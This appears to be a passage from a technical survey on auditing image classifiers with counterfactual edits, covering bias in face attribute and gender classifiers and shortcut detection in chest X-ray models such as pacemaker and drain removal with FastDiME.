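They compare it with the reconstruction $G(E(x,a), a)$ rather than the original photograph, so that flaws in the reconstruction do not count as effects of the attribute.

In an audit of a classifier for CelebA's "attractive" label, which records the annotators' opinions, pale skin had the most positive average effect on the prediction and baldness the most negative. Bias was measured as the share of images that flipped to "attractive" minus the share that flipped to "not attractive". Giving people brown hair and pale skin changed 18.6% of the predictions, 94% of them towards "attractive", for a bias of 0.164. Brown hair alone had a bias of 0.041, so pale skin seems to matter more.

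Brightening the whole picture changed even more predictions, 19.2%, but almost equally in both directions, so the bias was −0.001. This control suggests that a lighter picture is not enough to make the classifier predict "attractive". It also shows a problem with the paper's theoretical claim that zero bias implies counterfactual fairness, which requires each person to get the same prediction before and after the change. Opposite flips cancel in the bias measure, so it can be zero while a fifth of people get a different prediction.

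In a separate test, 66 people were shown pairs of images, one edited and one a reconstruction, and tried to pick the edited one. They were right 5.15 times out of ten on average, about the same as guessing. The edits were therefore as realistic as the reconstructions, but they could still have changed the wrong attributes.

In most of these experiments, no attribute affected any other, so the causal graph made no further changes. The exception was age, which could also change grey hair, glasses and a receding hairline. Making young people old gave a bias of −0.136, and making old people young gave 0.087. These figures combine the effects of everything the graph changed.

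### Direct and total effects

An auditor can separate these effects by deciding what to hold fixed. Write $x(a, m)$ for the picture of someone of age $a$ with hair and glasses $m$, and $m(a)$ for the hair and glasses they would have at that age. Following Pearl's definitions, which *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) applies to images, the effects of ageing on the classifier's score are

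$$\text{direct} = f\bigl(x(\text{old}, m(\text{young}))\bigr) - f\bigl(x(\text{young}, m(\text{young}))\bigr),$$

$$\text{total} = f\bigl(x(\text{old}, m(\text{old}))\bigr) - f\bigl(x(\text{young}, m(\text{young}))\bigr).$$

In one example from Bjøru and colleagues, their age classifier labelled a woman as young, and still did after the generator made her old without changing her hair or adding glasses. The direct effect of age on her prediction was therefore zero. But adding grey hair, glasses or both to the older face changed the prediction to "old". The total effect is the probability that ageing her would flip the prediction in one of these ways, which is 12.1% under their causal graph.

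They call such a figure a probability of sufficiency. For an attribute $z$ and a prediction $\hat y$, both coded 0 or 1, it is

$$P\bigl(\hat y_{\text{do}(z=1)} = 1 \mid z = 0,\ \hat y = 0\bigr),$$

where $\text{do}(z=1)$ means setting the attribute and letting the graph change whatever depends on it. It is much like the one-way flip rate $S_y^{0\to1}$, but counts only faces that do not already have the attribute.

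The woman's 12.1% depends on celebrities' hair as well as on the classifier. Few people in CelebA have grey hair, and the fitted graph implies that only about 7% of the young women without grey hair would have it if they were old, compared with 22% of the men. Her total effect would be larger with the same classifier if the population dyed its hair less. Including the graph made little difference across everyone the classifier labelled as young, since ageing flipped 96.6% of the predictions without it and 97.2% with it.

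The causal graph mattered more for make-up and the attractiveness classifier. Among young women without make-up whom the classifier had called unattractive, adding make-up alone flipped 35.3% of the predictions. The figure rose to 41.0% when the edit also included the pointy-looking nose and arched eyebrows that the graph treats as effects of make-up. Make-up can change how a nose looks, but the researchers learned most of the graph from correlations in CelebA and used a language model to help decide the direction of the arrows. If women with pointy noses just happen to wear more make-up in these photographs, the additional flips are not an effect of make-up.

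Bjøru and colleagues prefer the total effect because the direct effect depends on which attributes are in the graph. If age is the only attribute, all of its effect is direct. If the graph also includes every visible sign of age, the direct effect is zero, because holding those signs fixed leaves nothing in the image for age to change. The total effect is the same in both cases, provided the graph's arrows are correct. This is a good reason to use it when asking how a classifier would treat people as they get older. Someone who wants to know which visible feature the classifier responds to still needs to change features, such as hair, one at a time.

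Denton and colleagues' "young" direction gives neither effect exactly, because it changes whatever distinguished the photographs labelled young from the rest, whether or not age caused the difference. They acknowledge that their latent space does not model causation.

### Sex and hair length

The choice of which features to edit can reverse the result of an audit. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited the apparent sex of people in CelebA photographs, an edit that Denton and colleagues and Dash and colleagues had both avoided. They included features such as facial hair, jawline and hairline, but excluded hair length because it is correlated with these features but not caused by them. The same reason applied to make-up, but their editing model removed it so often that they allowed it to change. Human annotators discarded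 the edits that failed in other ways.

Jung and colleagues tested a classifier for blond hair. Changing the apparent sex of the person in the photograph flipped 10.3% of its predictions. They then trained a version to respond alike to a photograph and its edited copy, which reduced this to 2.5%. But changing hair length flipped 20.4% of the new version's predictions, up from 15.3% for the original. The largest gap between men's and women's error rates on real photographs also grew, from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points. They think the classifier had used both sex characteristics and hair length as shortcuts, and relied more on hair length once training discouraged it from using sex characteristics.

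Dash and colleagues repaired their attractiveness classifier in much the same way, by penalising differences between its outputs for reconstructed and edited images. The bias for black hair and pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, with almost no loss of accuracy. They checked the repair with the same kinds of edit they had used in training, so the classifier could have started to rely more on some other attribute without their noticing.

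Jung and colleagues trained a third version to match the original classifier's average output for each photograph and its edited copy. Changing sex flipped 4.4% of its predictions, and changing hair length flipped 10.9%. The gap in error rates fell to 13.2 points. An auditor who edited only the sex characteristics would have preferred the version with the 51-point gap.

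## Matched synthetic faces and the errors of gender classifiers

Jung and colleagues found that testing a classifier on edited photographs and comparing its error rates on real ones can lead to different conclusions. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) set out to compare the two approaches. They tested gender classifiers, which label a face as male or female, on real portraits and then on generated faces matched as closely as possible. On the real portraits, the classifiers did worst on dark-skinned women. On the matched faces, hair length affected the classifiers' errors, but skin tone hardly did.

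### The gap in the parliamentarians' portraits

The finding they wanted to test comes from Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, who collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They ran three companies' gender classifiers on the portraits and got these error rates:

| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
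|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Picture quality does not seem to explain the gap. In the South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting, the classifiers mislabeled 24% to 36% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned women. But this comparison is observational, so anything correlated with dark skin in these portraits could be the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru mention facial geometry and the ways people display gender as possible causes.

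Hair length is another attribute associated with classifier errors. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) assembled a near-copy of the dataset and used it to test the version of IBM's classifier available in August 2018. The classifier correctly identified the gender of 82.5% of the dark-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group. Among dark-skinned women, its accuracy was 92% for those with long hair and 75% for those with short hair, compared with 99.5% and 90% among light-skinned women. Short hair was also more common among the dark-skinned women (72%) than the light-skinned women (46%).

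These figures suggest that hair length explains only part of the gap. The classifier did worse on dark-skinned women at either hair length. If only 46% of them had had short hair, their accuracy would have risen by about 4 percentage points (0.26 × 17), but the gap was 16 points. Classifiers trained on faces with the hair cropped out also showed a gap. One of them correctly classified 66% of the dark-skinned women and 81% of the light-skinned women.

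They tested skin tone by recolouring the skin in the portraits, and concluded that it had little effect. The more realistic of their two methods corrected the classifier's prediction for nine of the 212 dark-skinned women, and the simpler one corrected five. The classifier had originally misclassified only about 37 of these women, so the more realistic method corrected about a quarter of the errors. I would call this a modest effect of skin tone rather than none.

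### Building a grid of matched faces

Muthukumar and colleagues did not try to edit hair, because they knew of no convincing way to change a hairstyle without changing the rest of the face. Balakrishnan and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on portraits from Flickr. Like Denton and colleagues, they looked for attribute directions in the latent space, but they learned these directions from people's ratings of 5,000 generated faces. They did not use a trained classifier to rate the faces, because its biases could have carried over into the edits.

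For each attribute $k$, a linear model predicts the rating from the code $z$ as $n_k \cdot z + b_k$, where $n_k$ has length 1. The codes for which this equals zero form a neutral plane, where hair, for example, is on the border between short and long. The method starts from a random code and moves it onto the neutral plane for one attribute by replacing it with

$$z - (n_k \cdot z + b_k)\, n_k.$$

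The method then does the same for the next attribute. Each move can push the code slightly off the previous planes, so the method repeats the cycle until the code lies on all of them. This took fewer than 50 rounds. The resulting code, $z_0$, generates a face with neutral values for skin tone, hair length and gender.

Moving along $n_{\text{hair}}$ from there would also change the gender rating if the two directions overlap. Suppose their dot product is 0.5. One unit of hair then adds half a unit of gender. Subtracting the overlap gives a new direction,

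$$v_{\text{hair}} = n_{\text{hair}} - 0.5\, n_{\text{gender}},$$

which is at right angles to $n_{\text{gender}}$, so moving along it leaves the predicted gender unchanged. It raises the hair rating by only 0.75, so a full unit of hair takes 1.33 times $v_{\text{hair}}$. With more attributes, each $v_k$ has to be at right angles to every other attribute's $n$, and the edited code is

$$z = z_0 + \sum_k c_k\, \frac{v_k}{v_k \cdot n_k},$$

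where $c_k$ is the chosen value of attribute $k$.

This step is called orthogonalisation. Shortening the hair otherwise made faces look more masculine, and orthogonalisation made that change much less apparent. It can correct only for attributes that people have rated, and only as far as a linear model describes them.

The researchers chose two values each for skin tone, hair length and gender, and combined them in every possible way to make a grid of eight faces, which they call a transect. For example, a transect includes a pale-skinned woman with short hair and the same face with darker skin. They made 1,000 transects. The hair ranged only from short to medium length, so the experiment does not test very long hair.

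### Letting people decide what each face shows

A generated face has no true gender because it doesn't depict a real person, so the researchers used the gender that people perceived in the picture. They compare this to how people readily call the Venus de Milo female, although it is a piece of marble. Perceived gender is also close to what a gender classifier learns to predict, since its training labels usually record how someone looked to an annotator.

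The gender the generator was supposed to produce would be a poor substitute for the gender people perceive. In one grid, the generator was supposed to produce a woman, but people saw a man. If a classifier labeled that face "male", its label would match the judgment of everyone who looked at the picture, but would be counted as an error if scored against the intended gender.

Five people rated each face for gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up, smiling and how fake it looked. With 5,000 faces for learning the directions and 8,000 in the grids, that came to 13,000 × 8 × 5 = 520,000 ratings. At 1.2 cents each, the ratings cost about $6,200, and the work took about ten hours.

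The researchers then removed grid faces that looked fake or whose gender, skin tone or hair length was ambiguous, which left 5,713 of the 8,000 images. They also removed children and teenagers, to match the parliamentarians, which left 5,335. Many grids therefore lost some of their eight faces. If each image had independently had a 71% chance of passing the first round, only about 7% of grids would have kept all eight. The real share may be higher, because the losses probably clustered. But the analysis compares groups of faces across grids, and those groups are less closely matched than the original design suggests.

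### Measuring errors instead of scores

Denton and colleagues' smile audit measured the change in the classifier's score or prediction. Here the outcome is the error $e_i$, which is 1 if the classifier disagrees with the gender people saw in image $i$ and 0 if it agrees. Let $E_j^1$ be the error rate for faces with attribute $j$ and $E_j^0$ the rate for faces without it. In a perfectly controlled experiment, $E_j^1 - E_j^0$ estimates the attribute's average effect on error.

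An attribute's effect on error can be quite different from its effect on the score. As with flips, a change in score affects the error only if the score crosses the threshold. A classifier that treats short hair as a sign of a man will make more errors on short-haired women but fewer on short-haired men. Averaged over everyone, the effect of hair on error could be zero even if the classifier relied heavily on hair. The most informative results are therefore those split by gender.

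The matching was imperfect, so Balakrishnan and colleagues also used logistic regression to adjust for the differences that people's ratings revealed. If $p_i$ is the probability of an error on image $i$, the model is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij},$$

where each $x_{ij}$ is 1 or 0 depending on whether the image has attribute $j$. There were 17 of these inputs, including short hair, long hair, dark skin and make-up. The coefficient $\beta_j$ compares faces that differ in attribute $j$ but are alike in the others. It is not a change in percentage points. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of an error, which takes an error rate of 1% to 2%, but one of 20% to 33%.

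The adjustment has some weaknesses. It gives hair length a single coefficient for men and women, although the effects are probably opposite. It also holds make-up and beards fixed when it estimates the effect of gender, so the result is closer to a direct effect than a total one. The researchers acknowledge that the attributes' effects are not independent.

### Hair length mattered and skin tone did not

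The researchers tested two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a collection of photographs balanced by race, gender and age. On the researchers' own copy of the parliamentarians' portraits, both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial classifiers had.

On the generated faces, both classifiers again made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with shorter hair than on those with longer hair. Hair length made almost no difference for men. Among faces of the same gender and hair length, error rates showed no consistent pattern by skin tone. For example, error rates for longer-haired women with light and dark skin did not differ significantly.

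The regression gave similar results. When Balakrishnan and colleagues rank the inputs by the size of their coefficients, facial hair comes first, followed by gender, hair length and make-up, with age and expression further down. Dark and light skin come last, with coefficients close to zero. The largest coefficients are at most about 1.5 in magnitude, which would multiply or divide the odds of an error by about 4.5.

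The experiment could easily have missed a skin-tone effect of one or two percentage points, but it should have detected one similar in size to the gaps in the real portraits. If the 5,335 faces were spread evenly, each of the eight groups would have about 670. The 95% interval for the difference between two groups' error rates would then extend about four points either way if the rates were near 20%, and about two if they were near 5%.

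The result for men is less convincing. Longer hair did not increase the classifiers' errors on men, but the generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. The researchers think this probably explains the result, since the longer hair may have made the classifiers more likely to label a face female while the beard made them more likely to label it male.

### How far the skin-tone result goes

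A similar problem could have hidden an effect of skin tone. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings. If the classifiers treat earrings as a sign of a woman, this would have reduced the error rate for dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed the problem only after collecting the ratings, which did not cover earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them. They point out that a later experiment could rate faces for earrings too, but someone has to notice each such feature first.

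I think a bigger limitation is that "dark skin" means different things in the two datasets. StyleGAN2 tends to generate white-looking faces because its training photographs contain many of them. The researchers steered it towards darker skin, but the faces in a matched pair are supposed to share the same facial structure. The dark-skinned women in the portraits were mostly African politicians, who differ from the Nordic politicians in more than skin tone. If the classifiers had trouble with facial features that are rare in their training data, changing skin tone alone would not show it. Muthukumar and colleagues still found a gap after cropping out the hair, which fits this explanation.

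Pruning could also have removed some of the most relevant faces, because it left out those whose gender people find ambiguous, and a classifier is likely to make more mistakes on them. Annotators may also share a classifier's bias. If both take a short-haired woman for a man, the experiment records a correct prediction.

Nobody ran the commercial classifiers from Microsoft, Face++ or IBM on the grids, which leaves another gap in the evidence. The researchers chose models that others could retrain, because a company can change its product at any time without notice. On the portraits, their models had a pattern of errors similar to that of the commercial systems, but two classifiers can fail on the same people for different reasons.

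None of this invalidates the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru measured. A classifier that misclassifies a third of dark-skinned women fails them whatever the cause. Matched faces can show how a classifier's output would change if only skin tone changed, but not how often it will fail on real people, which the observational study measures. Someone deciding whether to use a classifier needs the observational results, and someone trying to repair it needs both.

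Based on the portraits, Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, while based on the grids they suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as more children and teenagers. The first remedy may still be safer for dark-skinned women, because real photographs of them would include the relevant hairstyles and facial features even if nobody had worked out which ones mattered.

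The researchers also say that their measurements are a property of the algorithm and hold across populations. This seems too strong, because an average effect on error, like a flip rate, depends on how many faces start out close to the threshold. It also depends on which threshold is chosen. Errors were more common for women at the usual threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.8 gave the fewest errors overall.

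### Newer audits with diffusion editors

Later researchers applied the approach to face recognition, where a system decides whether two pictures show the same person. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) again combined synthetic faces with human ratings. *GANDiff-FR* (Reaj and Fahad, 2025) added a diffusion model to a GAN to control pose, lighting and expression in 10,000 generated faces.

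The main change since 2020 is that auditors can edit real photographs by typing an instruction. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, used Google's Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people at work, covering five racial categories and two genders. Clothes, background and pose were meant to stay the same. The edits changed skin tone and facial features together, so the audit can detect a response to facial structure that changing skin tone alone would miss, but it cannot separate the effects of the two.

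They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, instead of gender classifiers. The models tended to choose the man when asked which of two versions of a person appeared to earn more, and the woman when asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching. These questions have no correct answer, so the results measure preferences rather than error rates. The 480 images come from only 48 originals, which limits how widely the results apply.

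People still need to check the edited faces, even though image editors have improved. After five annotators judged their edits, Jung and colleagues kept only 230 of 720 from CelebA and 144 of 632 from another collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild. A second group of annotators found that the edit had worked in at least 96% of the remaining pairs.

Unrequested changes are still common. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, six editors made about 25 per 100 instructions, and more in images of dark-skinned men and older people. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, asked three editors for edits such as showing the person as a cleaner or a chief executive. No instruction mentioned race or skin tone, but AI judges found lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the results. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for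 white people. Human raters saw less lightening on average, but they also found a difference by race. An auditor who used one of these editors to change clothing could therefore mistake an effect of skin tone for an effect of clothes.

Gender classifiers still often misclassify Black women in some tests. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran three classifiers on faces from two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two popular programs, InsightFace and DeepFace, correctly classified only 39.5% and 32.5% of the Black women from the older version, and 58.5% each from the newer one. The third, FairFace, correctly classified at least 95.5% of the women in every racial group, so the gap is avoidable on these images, whatever its cause.

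However, results on generated faces may not hold for photographs. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) audits programs that rate how attractive or well made a picture is. The measured preference about skin lightness was large on generated faces (−0.211), but small and opposite in sign on real photographs (+0.032). For the photographs, the researchers changed the lightness of the skin pixels directly, much as Muthukumar and colleagues did in 2018. This avoids a generator's side effects but would not work for hair length.

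## Adding and removing pacemakers in chest X-rays

Removing an object from an image is harder than lightening or darkening skin, because the editor has to draw whatever was behind the object. A pacemaker in a chest X-ray usually appears as a small box near the collarbone, with wires running to the heart. Doctors implant pacemakers in people with heart trouble, so X-rays that show one are also more likely to show an enlarged heart, or cardiomegaly. A classifier trained to detect cardiomegaly could learn to rely on the pacemaker instead of the size of the heart. It might then do well on test images from the same hospital but badly on people with untreated heart disease, who need the diagnosis most.

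In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this kind of shortcut. Their editing method, FastDiME, is a faster version of DiME. Like DiME, it can search for edits that flip the classifier's prediction, but here they used it for an audit.

### A search guided by a pacemaker detector

The test involves two classifiers. One is a detector $g$, which predicts whether an X-ray shows a pacemaker. The other is the disease classifier $f$ that the researchers want to audit. To remove a pacemaker from an X-ray $x$, FastDiME looks for a realistic image $x'$ with a low value of

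$$\lambda_c\,\text{loss}\bigl(g(x'), \text{no pacemaker}\bigr) + \lambda_1 \lVert x' - x \rVert_1,$$

where the second term adds up the absolute pixel changes. The disease classifier doesn't appear in this formula. The researchers run it on both images only after the edit is finished, and record how much its score has changed.

If $f$ guided the edit, the test would be an ordinary counterfactual search, and the result might be a missing pacemaker, a smaller heart or both. Because the edit is instead selected for its effect on $g$, not $f$, the test measures how $f$ responds when the pacemaker disappears, and $f$'s score may stay the same.

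Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, used a disease classifier to guide the editing of an X-ray from a patient with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The classifier labeled the edited image healthy, although the diseased area looked unchanged. Kumar and colleagues explain that the classifier associated the disease with medical devices. They count this as a failure, and it is one for a doctor who wants to see what the patient's healthy lungs would look like, but it gives someone checking the classifier a reason to test the effect of devices.

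FastDiME is fast because it uses DVCE's one-step estimate of the clean image instead of DiME's full denoising at every step, and doesn't carry the gradient back through the diffusion model. It uses the gradient at the estimated clean image in place of the gradient at the noisy one, an approximation that becomes more accurate as the noise falls.

FastDiME edited 1,000 celebrity faces in 46 minutes, about 16 times as fast as DiME, which took just over 12 hours. The 20-fold speed-up that Weng and colleagues report matches a version without a mask, which took 36 minutes. On the standard smile test, FastDiME flipped slightly more predictions than DiME, but its images were less realistic (an FID of 4.18 against 3.17).

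The mask is there to keep the edit small. FastDiME edits the whole image for the first half of the denoising steps, while its estimates of the clean image are still blurred. After that, it compares each estimate with the original X-ray, marks the pixels that differ most and widens the marked areas. If $M$ is 1 in those areas and 0 elsewhere, it replaces the current noisy image $x'_t$ with

$$M \odot x'_t + (1-M) \odot x_t,$$

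where $x_t$ is the original X-ray with the same amount of noise added. The edit continues inside the mask, and everything outside goes back to the original. Nobody has to draw the mask, and it can change at every step. In a test on pacemakers, it reduced the average pixel change by 17% while the edits moved the detector's score just as far.

However, the mask is determined by the edit, not by the pacemaker's location. If the edit also substantially changes the outline of the heart, the mask includes the outline and the change stays. Sobieski and colleagues' region constraint avoids this by fixing the region in advance, but a person or program must first locate the device.

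### Classifiers with a known shortcut

To check whether the test works, Weng and colleagues planted shortcuts of different strengths. The pacemaker images came from CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays. In another collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the classifier had to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the shortcut was a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier that relied on drains would mostly find patients doctors had already diagnosed. This is a realistic worry, since *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) found signs of a drain shortcut in MedCLIP, a medical image model, without editing any images. The other shortcuts were rulers beside skin lesions, for a malignancy classifier, and smiles in CelebA, for an age classifier.

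For each task, the researchers chose training images to make three datasets. In the most biased one, every X-ray with cardiomegaly showed a pacemaker and no other X-ray did. In the next, 75% of the X-rays with cardiomegaly showed one, compared with 25% of the others. In the balanced dataset, half of each group did. The researchers trained a classifier on each dataset, then tested all three on images in which the shortcut, here the pacemaker, was unrelated to the disease. FastDiME removed the shortcut from images that had it and added it to those that did not.

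The table gives the average change in the classifier's score after each kind of edit, and the average size of the change regardless of direction. It also gives the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers measured AUROC on unedited images, some with the same bias as the training data and some balanced.

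| Task and shortcut | Positive training images with the shortcut | Shortcut removed | Shortcut added | Average size of change | AUROC, biased / balanced images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, pacemaker | 100% | −0.40 | +0.26 | 0.36 | 0.98 / 0.58 |
| | 75% | −0.14 | +0.03 | 0.15 | 0.80 / 0.71 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.12 | 0.72 / 0.73 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 100% | −0.04 | +0.22 | 0.13 | 0.98 / 0.65 |
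| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.10 | 0.07 | 0.87 / 0.73 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.03 | 0.70 / 0.71 |
| Malignancy, ruler | 100% | −0.15 | +0.20 | 0.19 | 0.98 / 0.70 |
| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.09 | 0.10 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
| | 50% | +0.04 | +0.03 | 0.09 | 0.87 / 0.85 |
| Age, smile | 100% | −0.36 | +0.27 | 0.32 | 0.98 / 0.65 |
| | 75% | −0.18 | +0.04 | 0.17 | 0.91 / 0.84 |
| | 50% | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.87 / 0.87 |

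For every task, the average size of the change ranks the three classifiers correctly. Weng and colleagues found the same trend with two more powerful kinds of network.

The percentages describe the training data, and a classifier could in principle have ignored the shortcut, but the most biased ones did not. The cardiomegaly classifier's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.58, close to guessing, once pacemakers no longer went with the disease. This drop alone doesn't establish that the classifier relied on the pacemaker itself. If pacemakers usually appeared with a text marker in the corner of the X-ray, the classifier might have learned either. Removing only the pacemaker would distinguish between the two.

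The average size of the change is less useful for comparing different tasks. It was 0.12 for the balanced cardiomegaly classifier, whose average signed changes in either direction were close to zero, and 0.13 for the pneumothorax classifier with the strongest planted shortcut, so a threshold could not reliably separate the two. Random effects of editing add up in this measure but tend to cancel in the signed averages, so the signed averages are better to check first.

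Adding a drain raised the most biased classifier's score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, even though the AUROC shows that this classifier depended heavily on the shortcut. The most likely explanation is that FastDiME did not remove the drains very well. In a separate test on images that contained the devices, its edits changed the pacemaker detector's score by 0.76 on average, but the drain detector's score by only 0.22.

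Some of the drain labels were also guesses. The NIH images had no drain labels for healthy patients, so the researchers trained a network on 3,543 labelled images and used its most confident predictions as labels for the rest. Drains seem hard to detect reliably. A similar network in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.84 on a balanced test set of just 60 images.

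### Control edits

The disease score may fall after an edit for reasons other than the missing pacemaker. For example, the generator could leave a patch that is slightly too smooth, and a classifier might respond to it even if people cannot see it. The balanced classifiers are a partial control for this, because they received the same edited images and their average scores changed little on the medical tasks. But someone auditing a hospital's classifier will rarely have a balanced copy for comparison.

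As a control, researchers can run FastDiME without asking for a change, by giving it an X-ray with a pacemaker and setting the target to "pacemaker". Another control is to erase and redraw a patch of similar size where there is no device. If the disease score changes as much as it did when FastDiME removed the pacemaker, the pacemaker is probably not the reason for the change.

Such controls can change how large an effect appears. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to remove objects from 500 everyday photographs and, as a control, told the same editor to leave the photographs unchanged. It measured how much each edit changed a vision-language model's answers, on a scale from 0 (the same probabilities) to 1 (completely different ones). The control edits scored 0.035 and the removals about 0.096. When the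 model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the scores were 0.079 and about 0.138, so the control had more than half the effect of the removal. The paper correctly concludes that editing traces do not explain the whole effect, but reporting 0.138 without the control would exaggerate how much the objects mattered.

Incomplete removal has the opposite effect, because the disease classifier may still respond to a few remaining wires. FastDiME gets no more useful guidance once the detector's prediction flips, which Weng and colleagues say causes most of its failures.

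The results contain a further sign of incomplete edits. Flipping every device in a balanced test set leaves it balanced, so the AUROC should stay about the same. For the most biased classifiers, it rose from 0.58 to 0.63 on cardiomegaly and from 0.70 to 0.79 on skin lesions. Incomplete edits could produce this rise because they make images with and without the shortcut look more alike, so the shortcut misleads the classifier less. An auditor could ask radiologists or use a separately trained detector to check whether the device is gone, then recalculate the effect for the images that pass. Dropping the others is legitimate because the disease classifier isn't used to choose them.

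The most serious threat is that the edit changes signs of the disease. If a pacemaker detector uses an enlarged heart as a clue, removing the pacemaker could also shrink the heart. For the medical images, Weng and colleagues trained their detectors only on patients with the disease, so the detectors could not use its presence as a clue, but they could still use its severity if patients with pacemakers had larger hearts than the others. Pacemaker wires also end in the heart, so removing them means redrawing part of the organ the diagnosis depends on.

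An auditor can measure the heart's width before and after the edit. A stricter control would remove only the box near the collarbone and leave every pixel of the heart unchanged. If the cardiomegaly score still fell, a change to the heart could not be the cause. If the score stayed the same, the classifier could still be using the wires as a shortcut.

### Newer audits of medical images

Several newer editors take written instructions. PRISM, by Kumar and colleagues, can remove devices from an X-ray when the description changes from a patient "with lots of medical devices" to one "without medical devices". It needs neither a mask nor a detector to guide the edit, which makes it convenient for audits, although Kumar and colleagues used it mainly to create extra training images.

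In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used a text-guided editor to audit four published models that each report many findings. They added one disease to a normal X-ray and measured the change in the scores for the others. Those scores changed in all four models. In Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another.

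Some of these predictions may have been right, though. A radiologist and a radiology resident read 800 of the edited images and saw an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) in 92% of those where the prompt asked for pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs. This is medically plausible, since heart problems often cause pulmonary oedema. But they also saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other prompts. A model that reports cardiomegaly in those images has detected something the editor added. The researchers therefore also compared the models' predictions with the readers' findings, which is a fairer test than comparing them with the prompt. The readers judged 93% of the images realistic, but had no real X-rays for comparison.

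Prompt wording is another source of error. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) gives an example in which making a man look old also added glasses, but only with some descriptions of the original photograph. Auditors who use text prompts should probably try several wordings and report how much the results vary.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) give their editor labelled attributes instead of prompts. One attribute is the direction of the X-ray. Patients too ill to stand are more often X-rayed from the front, so a classifier could use the direction as a shortcut for pleural effusion. The researchers planted this shortcut at ten strengths. The share of predictions that changed when they edited the direction rose from 11% with no bias to 47% with the strongest bias, while the AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and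 0.84. This is a more detailed version of the pacemaker test, and again the unbiased classifier's result was well above zero.

Devices remain difficult even for this editor. After it added or removed them, a separate classifier's output matched the intended result only 73% of the time. Xing and colleagues also make edits that should change nothing and edits that they then reverse, comparing the resulting images with the originals. An auditor could easily run the disease classifier on the same images to measure how much its score changes.

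Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, checked their edits against real images. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one maker's scanners, edited the test images to look as if they came from a second maker's, and compared the change in performance with the change on real X-rays from the second maker's scanners. The correlation between the two changes was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of several simple edits such as extra contrast or blur. When the edit changed the patient's recorded sex, the correlation was 0.85.

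The edited images reached 0.93 partly because they reproduced the overall direction of change, with performance falling on one maker's scanners and rising on the other's. They ranked the individual classifiers less accurately (a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 means the same order). On mammograms the correlation was 0.69, and the edits underestimated how much performance fell. Pacemaker edits could be checked in a similar way, because some patients will have had X-rays shortly before and after the implant.

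### Letting a language model choose the edits

All these audits begin with someone's suspicion about a device, a disease or a scanner. For everyday photographs, *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates the choice of what to test. One model writes a caption for a photograph, and a language model changes one thing in the caption, such as the background, an adjective or an object. Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match. A filter rejects changes to the object the classifier is supposed to recognise, so an edited picture of a dog sled should still show a dog sled.

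The language model is never given the classifier's predictions, so the average effect on accuracy is easier to interpret than in a benchmark like ImageNet-D. According to *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), ImageNet-D keeps the generated images that several classifiers get wrong.

Prabhu and colleagues tested four classifiers on 15 ImageNet classes known for misleading backgrounds. Accuracy fell by 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points on the edited images, and background changes affected the classifiers' confidence most. As a control, they passed the photographs through the same editor without changing the captions. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 points, so traces left by the editor do not explain the fall.

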